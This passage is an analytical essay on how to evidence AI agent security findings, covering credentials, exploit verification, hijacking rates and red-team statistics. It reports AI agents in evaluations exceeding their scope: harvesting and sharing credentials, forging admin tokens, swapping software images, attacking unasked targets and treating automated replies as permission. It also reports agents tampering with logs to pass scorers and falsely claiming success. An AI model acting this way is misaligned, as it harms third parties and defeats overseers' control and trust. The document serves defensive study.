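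One successful connection proves that a route exists, but showing that no route exists requires a complete list of routes, and every new connector can make that list out of date. Microsoft warns that connecting other companies' AI tools to SharePoint can create new pathways for data to leave a customer's control. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells its own assistant, but the same reasoning applies to its connectors.

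### Matching the evidence to the finding

Because settings can mislead in both directions, an auditor needs to know when they are sufficient evidence. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evidence sufficiency principle", under which an assessment is valid only if it produces enough evidence to establish the property in question. Reading code, for example, cannot show how a running agent responds to a hostile message. The group, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built an open-source scanner around this principle. The scanner divides an AI system into four layers and assigns to each the weakest kind of evidence that the group considers sufficient.

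| Layer | Weakest sufficient evidence | A finding in the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: servers and their settings | Signature: a known pattern that a scanner can observe | The payroll server publishes a settings file that contains a password |
| Protocol and capability: tools and add-ons | Semantic: reasoning about code or descriptions | The payroll tool's description contains hidden instructions |
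| Behaviour: the agent as it runs | Behavioural: interaction with the agent | The assistant sends bank details to someone who may not have them |
| Model: its resistance to manipulation | Statistical: results from many attempts | The model obeys one planted instruction in five |

Auditors should use the simplest method that produces the required evidence. A simple scan can find an exposed server faster than a language model can, and it returns the same result every time.

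The principle is hard to dispute, since it amounts to requiring sufficient evidence. The assignment of evidence to layers is a proposal that Yang and colleagues support by argument, without testing whether findings based on the weakest evidence are correct. Their own scanner gives reason for doubt at the infrastructure layer. It divides findings into three tiers. A verified finding comes from a probe that retrieved the sensitive content, a version-based finding means that the software's version is on a list of vulnerable ones, and an inferred finding means only that the software is present. Of the scanner's 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 require only the software's presence. When the scanner can't determine a version, it also reports the other rules for that software to avoid missing anything. All three tiers count as signature evidence, but only a verified finding comes close to showing that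 the weakness exists on the server being scanned.

The scheme also has no category for records of past events. An auditor could collect all four kinds of evidence about the mail assistant and still not know whether it read payroll on 3 March. The later kinds of evidence don't include the earlier ones either, so twenty conversations with the assistant might never reveal an unused permission that is easy to see in the matrix.

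### How many candidate paths survive a runtime check

Static analysis finds possible attack paths, and running the system can show which ones work. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps on 72 publicly known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects. One agent, the Analyzer, reads a project's source code and looks for paths from something an attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending a file. A second agent, the Exploiter, tries to carry out each attack against a running copy of the project. It may read the code but must attack through an interface that an attacker would have, such as an uploaded document. A separate verifier program decides whether the attack succeeded by checking for its effect, like a change to a protected file.

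In one path the Analyzer has to piece together, a function in AutoGPT, an early agent, added the owner's GitHub username and key to a web address supplied by the model. The function checked little more than whether the address used an encrypted connection, so an attacker who could influence the address could receive the key. As with Hardy's compiler, an outsider names the destination and the program adds its own authority. The researchers compared their system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the same model. Codex opened the file containing this function but moved on to another without reporting the path.

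In the first run, the Analyzer found 52 of the 72 known paths, and the Exploiter confirmed 43 of those 52, or 83 per cent. It confirmed all eight that began in outside material, such as a retrieved document, and 35 of the 44 that began at an interface the attacker could use directly. Over three runs, the system found and confirmed 59.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities on average. Codex's figure was 38.4 per cent with its default budget and 46.3 per cent when the researchers matched its budget to their system's.

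The 83 per cent is the share of candidates that the Exploiter confirmed, not the share that are real. Liang and colleagues had already run a working attack for every vulnerability before including it, so the nine paths that the Exploiter failed to confirm were real too. Even when they gave it a description of each vulnerability, the Exploiter succeeded only 88 per cent of the time. A candidate that fails a runtime check may therefore be a real weakness that the tester couldn't exploit.

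The figure also leaves out false candidates, because it covers only paths that match a known vulnerability. To see how many there might be, Liang and colleagues checked by hand all five candidates that the Analyzer reported for one project, OpenHands. Two were vulnerabilities of the kind they were looking for, one was a different but real security problem, and two were false. They warn that five candidates from one project are too few for a general rate, but the two false ones show that a well-documented path in the code can still be wrong.

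An agent's own report cannot replace the verifier's result. In 92 of its 216 default runs, Codex declared the task complete without having produced a working attack, and in 88 of those runs it still had budget left.

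## Credentials and invocation: found, valid, sufficient, used

The conclusion "The assistant saw a payroll key, so it could read payroll" depends on six premises. The reviewer did not establish all of them by finding the payslip program's token in the mail assistant's settings, though the conclusion may still be true.

| Premise | Check | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The string is a real credential | Ask the system that would have issued it | The string is a sample key from a manual |
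| It is still valid | Ask the service which account it belongs to | The token expired last week |
| Its scope covers payroll | Compare the scope with payroll's own rules | The token lets its holder read only holiday dates |
| A route exists | Connect from the assistant's own environment | The firewall blocks the assistant's server |
| The assistant will send the request | Give it realistic messages many times | It declines, or answers without calling the payroll tool |
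| Payroll acts on the request | Request a harmless record and examine the reply | Payroll holds the request until a manager approves it |

A claim that an assistant saw a key also needs evidence, because the file containing the key may sit in a folder that the assistant could open but never did. An assistant can also use a key that never entered its model's context, because the harness can store the key and attach it to each request.

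Security teams sometimes plant fake credentials as decoys. SANS, a security training organisation, advises defenders to use them liberally because agents can't easily tell them from valid credentials. If the mail assistant tries a decoy, the company learns that the assistant had the string, could reach the service that checks it, and sent a request. Since the decoy unlocks nothing, the attempt doesn't show that the assistant could have read any data.

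### Four checks that do little harm

With the owner's consent, a tester can check most of the premises without reading sensitive data such as salaries. Even the least intrusive check needs consent, because asking a service about someone else's key means presenting that key to the service.

An identity query to a service returns the account a credential belongs to. A normal reply shows that the credential is real and was valid at that moment. It doesn't show that the credential gives access to payroll. If the tester sent the query from a laptop, it also doesn't show that the assistant's server can reach the service.

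In a dry run, a service reports whether it would allow a request but does not carry it out. This is a better check of scope because the service applies its own rules to the specific request. The real request could still fail if a quota ran out or an administrator changed the rules in the meantime. Like any request a tester sends by hand, a dry run does not test the assistant's own behaviour.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said that "every destructive cloud API call the agent made, it made with DryRun=True" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). He concludes that the agent was mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.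 The dry runs fit that reading, but an attacker who planned to delete data later might also start by finding out what it was allowed to delete.

The remark applies only to destructive calls to cloud services. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes changes that agents made elsewhere, such as starting new workloads on Hugging Face's clusters and modifying a private code repository. The dry runs were also real requests, which the agent sent without the owner's consent. An accurate report would state that the agent tested whether it could carry out destructive operations, and that these tests destroyed nothing.

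The company can test read access by adding an invented employee to the live payroll, with an account number that exists nowhere else. A tester then asks the assistant for that employee's details. If the number appears in the reply, the credential, its scope and the route all worked for that record. The payroll system may apply stricter rules to other records, such as directors' pay, and the test doesn't show whether the assistant looks up records without being asked.

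To test writing with a read-back, the tester has the assistant change the invented employee's job title, then looks up the record from a different account. The tester uses a separate account because the assistant may report a change that payroll never saved. A successful read-back shows that the new value is there, but another program could have written it. An unchanged value is harder to interpret, because someone may have made a change and then reversed it.

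Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. However, a commentary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the absence of an unauthorised software release does not mean that nobody had write access. OpenAI's report includes an example. On 13 July, agents modified a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal was later closed and its branch deleted, with no merge or release. Checking only the released software would not have revealed that the agents had write access and had used it.

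### Credential findings in the Hugging Face incident

On 10 July, according to OpenAI's report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that their accounts had write access to the platform, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board where other agents could pick them up. This establishes the credentials' validity and part of their scope, as well as their discovery. OpenAI's description of this step does not specify how the agent confirmed the write access. Reading the service's description of each account would have shown the agent only what the rules allowed, while writing something would also have shown that the platform would act on a request.

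The "14 keys with write access to Hugging Face" were users' keys, which did not by themselves give control of the company's servers. OpenAI attributes the later break-in to exposed credentials together with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's infrastructure. An agent published a dataset on the platform, and a flaw in how a production server processed it caused the server to disclose confidential information, including further credentials. The ability to publish a dataset was therefore far more useful to the agents than its scope suggests.

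In a second finding, an agent running on GPT-5.6 obtained a temporary credential belonging to one of Hugging Face's production machines, and the cluster's control system accepted it as that machine's identity. The agent could read information about the machine and the workload on it, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets. "The agent obtained a valid production credential" would be true but would overstate the agent's access, which "the system denied the agent access" would understate. A clear report would list which requests succeeded and which did not.

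The refusals also apply only to that credential. Other agents had gained different access to Hugging Face's production systems and used it to read stored secrets. A refusal shows only what one identity could not do at one time, and agents that share what they find may hold many identities.

In a third case, another GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. All six premises held, even though this agent was not the one that found the credential.

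### Expiry and revocation

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of them, or replaced them so that the old ones should no longer work. An identity query with either of those two that day would presumably have failed, but the failure would not have shown whether the credential worked from 11 to 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Reports should therefore give the time of a validity check as well as its result.

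SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, which reduce how long a stolen key is useful. How short-lived they need to be depends on the attacker's speed. OpenAI reports that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single Hugging Face workload to having administrative access across several clusters. A token that expired after a day could have remained valid throughout that period.

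Revoking a token may also fail to end access if the attacker can make another. Some services sign their tokens with a secret key and accept any token with a valid signature. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation recovered signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator token, which OpenAI's internal package service accepted. A list of revoked tokens would not have shown that the agents could regain access, because the new token did not exist until they made it.

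Approvals can also lapse. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies agents that read an approval, prepare a request and send it later, when the owner may have changed their mind. The paper examines 17 published advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example after the approved script was rewritten.

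He then gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted them to a change, all five mostly completed the tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, the owner had revoked approval for twelve production changes. A service that checked only the state of the resource applied all twelve, while one that rechecked the approval as it wrote each change applied none. A successful request is therefore poor evidence that its approval was still in force.

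Santos-Grueiro also shows how separate true facts can lead to a false conclusion. An owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves the change for that version too but later revokes the second approval. The version 7 approval is still live, and the revoked one names the current version, so a program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. He proposes requiring one justification J that passes every check (∃J ∀check), which is stricter than requiring each check to be passed by some justification (∀check ∃J).

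All six premises have to be true of the same credential at the same time. Suppose the mail assistant holds an old token that covers payroll but has expired, and a new one that is valid but covers only mail. An auditor could correctly note that the assistant has a valid token and that it has a token covering payroll, then wrongly conclude that it can read payroll, which neither token allows.

### Using a key for someone else

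Companies often test whether an agent will reveal its keys. An agent that passes this test can still use those keys on an attacker's behalf. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this resource hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's purposes without obtaining the resource or its credentials. It resembles the confused deputy problem.

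The researchers had a language model generate 300 scenarios, each with three versions of the attacker's message, for 900 prompts. They divided the resources into six categories and ran each prompt in an isolated workspace, where local programs imitated the services and recorded what the agent did. In a paired experiment, they changed only the request and kept the resource, the attacker's goal and the tools the same. In one version the attacker asked for the resource itself or a means of controlling it, and in the other the attacker asked the agent to use the resource on the attacker's behalf. The table gives attack success rates for OpenClaw, a widely used agent harness, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

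| Category | Examples | Attacker asks for the resource | Attacker asks the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Graphics processors, storage | 5.4% | 76.9% |
| Condition | Keys, repository permissions | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| Energy | Model quotas, cloud budgets | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Social and symbolic | Official accounts, authorship of code | 6.0% | 85.3% |
| Information and knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 20.7% | 87.3% |
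| Interaction | Company email, approval workflows | 5.4% | 68.9% |
| All | | 7.4% | 84.1% |

The agent almost never handed over a key or permission, but it used one for the attacker in 92 per cent of cases. Across four models, direct requests succeeded 3.4 to 7.6 per cent of the time overall, and hijacking succeeded 70.0 to 89.6 per cent of the time. When Codex replaced OpenClaw as the harness for the same DeepSeek model, hijacking succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time.

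These rates mainly measure one premise, whether the agent will send the request. The simulated environments supplied the resources, the routes, and the services that would respond, so the study can't show how often a real company's systems would have blocked the attacker. The ordinary OpenClaw agent was also tested without an added safety policy, whereas many companies would give their agents some rule about whom to serve. Adding such a policy to the agent's instructions lowered the rate to 57.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 90.4 to 64.6 per cent.

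The scoring may lean towards counting attacks as successes. Fixed rules decided the clear cases, and a language model judged the rest. The procedure included a second check when the model first judged a run safe, but the paper describes no such check for runs it judged unsafe. Even so, a gap of more than 60 percentage points between the two kinds of request is too large for this possible bias alone to explain.

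Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks outside the simulation, on agents they had deployed themselves. One agent, on the social network Moltbook, used its own model key to run an evaluation for the attacker. The other, in a group on the workplace chat service Lark, trained a model for the attacker on its owner's graphics processors. Neither agent disclosed a credential. These cases show that hijacking can work with real services, but not that anyone has hijacked an unwilling victim's agent.

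The researchers' proposed defence uses the requester's identity. Before the agent starts, a small model identifies which resource a message asks for and what the agent would do with it, and ordinary code then looks up whether the requester is allowed to request that action on that resource. This reduced successful attacks on OpenClaw to 23.6 per cent, while the agent still completed 89.3 per cent of legitimate tasks. In the attack tests, the rules allowed strangers only to check a resource's status, so the remaining successes came from messages the small model misclassified.

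### Evidence that an invocation occurred

An investigator who wants to know whether the mail assistant requested payroll records on 3 March could use four kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are the agent's own statement, the harness's record of tool calls, the payroll system's record, and a change that someone else observed. Evidence is weaker if a mistake by the agent or an attempt to deceive could more easily produce it when no request was made.

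An agent can make a statement without any evidence for it, and the reliability of its statements varies with the task. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Codex often declared success without having produced a working attack. Unfounded claims of success were rare in the hijacking study, where other reasons accounted for all of the failed attacks on three models and 99.4 per cent of those on Gemini-3.5-Flash. A statement is more useful when an investigator can check part of it. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent reported on the message board that a cloud storage credential was valid and named the storage area it belonged to. The owner of that storage could compare the claim with its own logs.

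A tool-call record is better evidence because the harness writes it, but a request in the record may never have reached payroll. The agent may also try to alter the record. Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found agents trying to tamper with logs so that an automated scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI found similar attempts but states that none it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own systems, and it can't cover unnoticed attempts. Companies should keep these records where the agent has no write access.

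Long records are also hard to interpret. According to SANS, Hugging Face's responders had to work through more than 17,000 events, cluttered with agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malicious software. An investigator who finds an attack described in such a record still has to establish that the attack took place.

The payroll system's log records each request, the credential sent with it and whether the system carried it out. The agent normally has no control over this log, but it may be able to change it if it gains administrator rights over the system. Shared credentials, as in the payroll example, are a more common weakness. OpenAI, for instance, gave many of its research workloads the same credential for its package service.

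An independently observed change, such as a new bank account number that the payroll manager notices, can prove that a write occurred even if every log is missing. It doesn't identify who made the change or what followed from it. In July, an agent replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package cache with one of its own in order to get a workload to run it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the false image, and the changed cache is not itself evidence that one did.

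Reading a record usually changes nothing, so the investigator has to rely on logs to establish whether the mail assistant read the forty payroll records. The best evidence would be forty entries in the payroll log that match, by time and employee, forty calls recorded by the assistant's harness. The match would also distinguish the assistant's requests from those of the payslip program, which uses the same token, because the harness would not record the payslip program's requests.

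## Test results: what successes and failures show about capability

An auditor cannot tell from settings or credentials whether the mail assistant will send a payroll request when a message asks for one. A tester has to send it such a message, usually many times, and then interpret the results.

A single success shows that the outcome is possible under the conditions of the test. If the assistant emails an invented employee's bank details to the tester just once in twenty attempts, the claim that it cannot do so under those conditions is false. The tester still has to rule out mistakes, such as the assistant remembering the details from an earlier session or the tester accidentally including them in the message. Repeating the attack from a clean start rules out most such mistakes, especially if a second person does it.

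A genuine success may not repeat every time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition and found that many did not work reliably even on the same model.

A success rate estimates how often an outcome occurs. A company needs one to compare two agents or to find out whether a new filter helps. The estimate depends on which outcomes the tester counts as successes and what the tester divides that count by.

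### Attempts, test cases and runs

An attempt is one try at producing the unwanted outcome, such as one message to the mail assistant. A test case is a defined situation, such as a specific message asking for a specific record, and the tester may make several attempts at it. A run is one session of an agent from start to finish. An agent working on its own may make hundreds of attempts in one run.

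Suppose the tester writes five different messages, sends each one four times, and receives the bank details four times. The success rate is 20 per cent of attempts. If one message worked every time, 20 per cent of test cases succeeded, and the company can look for what is special about that message. If four messages worked once each, 80 per cent of test cases succeeded at least once, and the weakness is much more general.

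The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was far larger. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Participants planted text in emails, web pages and code to make agents do something harmful and hide it from the user. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

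Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. They report rates per attempt, which ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent) with Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate per attempt estimates the chance that an average attempt by these participants succeeds, but the share of scenarios with at least one success is more useful to a company that expects many people to keep trying.

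The success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Usually, the agent had to both carry out the harmful action and conceal it in its final response. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant to a company worried about leaked bank details, because the leak happens whether or not the agent conceals it.

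Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and failed experiments, so a skilled attacker who reuses a message that has already worked could do considerably better. The models date from 2025, and later rounds may give different results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

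### Attempted and completed attacks

An attack on an agent can fail because the agent cannot reach the resource, because it never attempts the unwanted act, or because it attempts the act but does not complete it. A single success rate does not distinguish these causes. Recording separately whether the agent could reach the resource, whether it attempted the act, and whether it completed the act shows where the attack failed.

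In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use websites. They ran private copies of GitLab, a site for managing code, and the forum Reddit, and planted instructions in posts and comments that ordinary users can write. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account. The researchers combined each goal with two ordinary user tasks and two wordings of the instruction, which gave 84 test cases.

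The researchers checked in advance that every goal was achievable on these sites and directed each agent to the page with the planted text. This design guaranteed reach. A language model then read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A fixed rule checked the website's final state to determine whether the attacker's goal was met. Four of the thirteen settings show how far the two scores can diverge.

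| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, trained to rank instructions by source | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no added defence | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 54% | 0% | 30% |

Attacks affected the o1 agent in six cases out of seven but succeeded in one out of six, and a report could accurately cite either figure. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the agents' limited skill. Hijacked agents often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, which the researchers call "security through incompetence". This protection disappears as agents improve, and they have improved a great deal since these tests.

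The two zeros in the table also have different explanations. GPT-4o completed most of its users' tasks and rarely followed the planted text, so its zero is partly due to resistance. The GPT-4o-mini agent began following the attacker in more than half of the cases but completed fewer than a third of its users' tasks. If a company replaced GPT-4o-mini with a more capable model that was equally easy to divert, the result would probably rise above zero.

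### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 per cent.

A measured average of 5 per cent does not justify this calculation, because it could mean either that every message works one time in twenty or that one message in twenty always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 25 times still has only a 5 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who tries all twenty messages is certain to succeed.

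CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test in which repeated attempts raised the attack success rate. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces developed at ETH Zurich, to attack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent.

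If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, 25 failures in a row would have had a probability below one in a billion, and the average success rate over 25 attempts would have been almost 100 per cent. Differences between the tasks can explain the shortfall. For example, five hypothetical tasks with success rates of 100, 95, 75, 15 and 0 per cent average 57 per cent. Over 25 attempts, their chances of at least one success are roughly 100, 100, 100, 98 and 0 per cent, which average 80 per cent. Repetition helps the fourth task a lot, the second and third less, and the other two not at all.

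Another reason CAISI recommends looking at each task separately is that the consequences differ so much. A low success rate for the ransom attack may matter more than a high one for the harmless email.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model and try it on others. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Counting these as 63 separate discoveries would overstate the number of weaknesses found, though a single attack that works so widely is still worrying. Defenders can also learn from earlier attempts, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message.

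### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. "Unsanctioned" here means outside the boundary that AISI intended, but as OpenAI points out in its own account, the instructions did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

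Ten of the 122 runs (8.2 per cent) included at least one unsanctioned action. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but 19/122 is not a share of runs because several of the actions came from the same run.

A Wilson interval shows how much chance alone could have affected the 8.2 per cent. For an observed share s in n runs, it contains every underlying rate p for which s is within 1.96 standard errors of p:

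|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An observed rate of 10 in 122 runs gives an interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If the runs were independent and shared a single underlying rate, intervals calculated this way would contain that rate about 95 per cent of the time.

AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5.

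| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The pooled 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs and each model's rate had stayed the same, the pooled figure would have been about 3.4 per cent, which lies outside the interval. No model in the test is known to have a rate of 8.2 per cent, so a company choosing one of them should look at that model's row.

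Even the separate rows combine different settings. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have a common cause, and the intervals understate the uncertainty. The runs show that such behaviour is possible and suggest that it was more common with Mythos 5. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

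### Attacking when asked and attacking unasked

A capability test measures whether an agent can do something when asked. A propensity test measures how often an agent does something unwanted without being asked, while working on a different task. A report can describe either result as "the agent carried out an attack", but a company worried about malicious users needs capability results, while one worried about its own agent needs propensity results.

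AISI's Zero Energy test measures whether an agent can take administrative control of a fictional research company's research systems when told to. The company's simulated network has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's underlying success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so its success under these conditions was reliable.

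The test conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attack, and an error in a router's settings let the models pass as computers already inside the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The result supports the narrower claim that these models can take over a similar network when asked to, if nobody responds to the attack.

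On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra's propensity to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. In the simulation, such an attack was outside the scope of the agent's task. The model completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI had also given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made unusual methods look more attractive.

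Help Net Security gives these percentages without the number of runs. A rate of 29.2 per cent could come from 7 runs in 24, with a Wilson interval of about 15 to 49 per cent, or from 140 in 480, with an interval of about 25 to 33 per cent.

The attacks were "unasked" in that nobody had told GPT-6 Astra to attack those targets, but nobody had refused it permission either. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, which is better evidence that it will exceed a stated limit.

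Measuring propensity by counting completed attacks makes the result depend on capability too. GPT-5.5's count of zero could mean that it never tried to attack, or that it tried and failed. AISI could tell these apart by scoring attempts separately, or by asking GPT-5.5 to carry out the attack and seeing whether it can. The main limitation AISI gives is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. It could become more careful because it suspects a test, or less careful because it believes nobody will get hurt.

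The security firm Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's statement that, in its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the agents faced different tasks, but OpenAI's 0 per cent result did not carry over to AISI's test.

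### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the company installs a new filter and the tester sends the mail assistant 60 more messages, none of which extracts any bank details. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent, and is smaller for any higher p. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is therefore about 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 5 per cent.

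This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval for the same result is 6.0 per cent, so the two kinds of bound are not directly comparable.

A rate just under the bound could still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. The table shows the bound for different numbers of trials and the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts if the true rate equaled the bound.

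| Trials with no success | Upper 95% bound | Chance of success in 25 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 71% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Sending 299 emails to a mail assistant is cheap, but in Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

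More trials reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. The calculation treats the 60 messages as a random sample of those an attacker would send. If the tester wrote them all in an afternoon, the bound applies only to messages like those. In *WASP*, a result of no successes in 84 trials would give an upper bound of 3.5 per cent, but the 84 cases combined a few handwritten templates, so the bound does not cover an attacker who writes something better.

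### The premises of "it cannot"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which claims that the system could not cause a particular harm even if someone tried to make it do so. If the evidence is that the agent never succeeded in testing, the argument must assume that the tests covered the available routes, the agent made its best effort, the testers would have noticed a success, and the test resembled real use.

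Coverage is hard to show because attackers adapt. When CAISI and AISI wrote new attacks for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11 per cent for the best existing attack to 81 per cent. They developed the attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the increase did not come from fitting attacks to particular tasks. In *MUZZLE*, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea criticise existing evaluations of web agents for relying on fixed attack templates and hand-picked places to plant text.

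One response is to measure how long a skilled attacker needs. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Reporting only that every system could be bypassed would have hidden this real progress. The longer times still don't support a claim that the safeguards cannot be bypassed.

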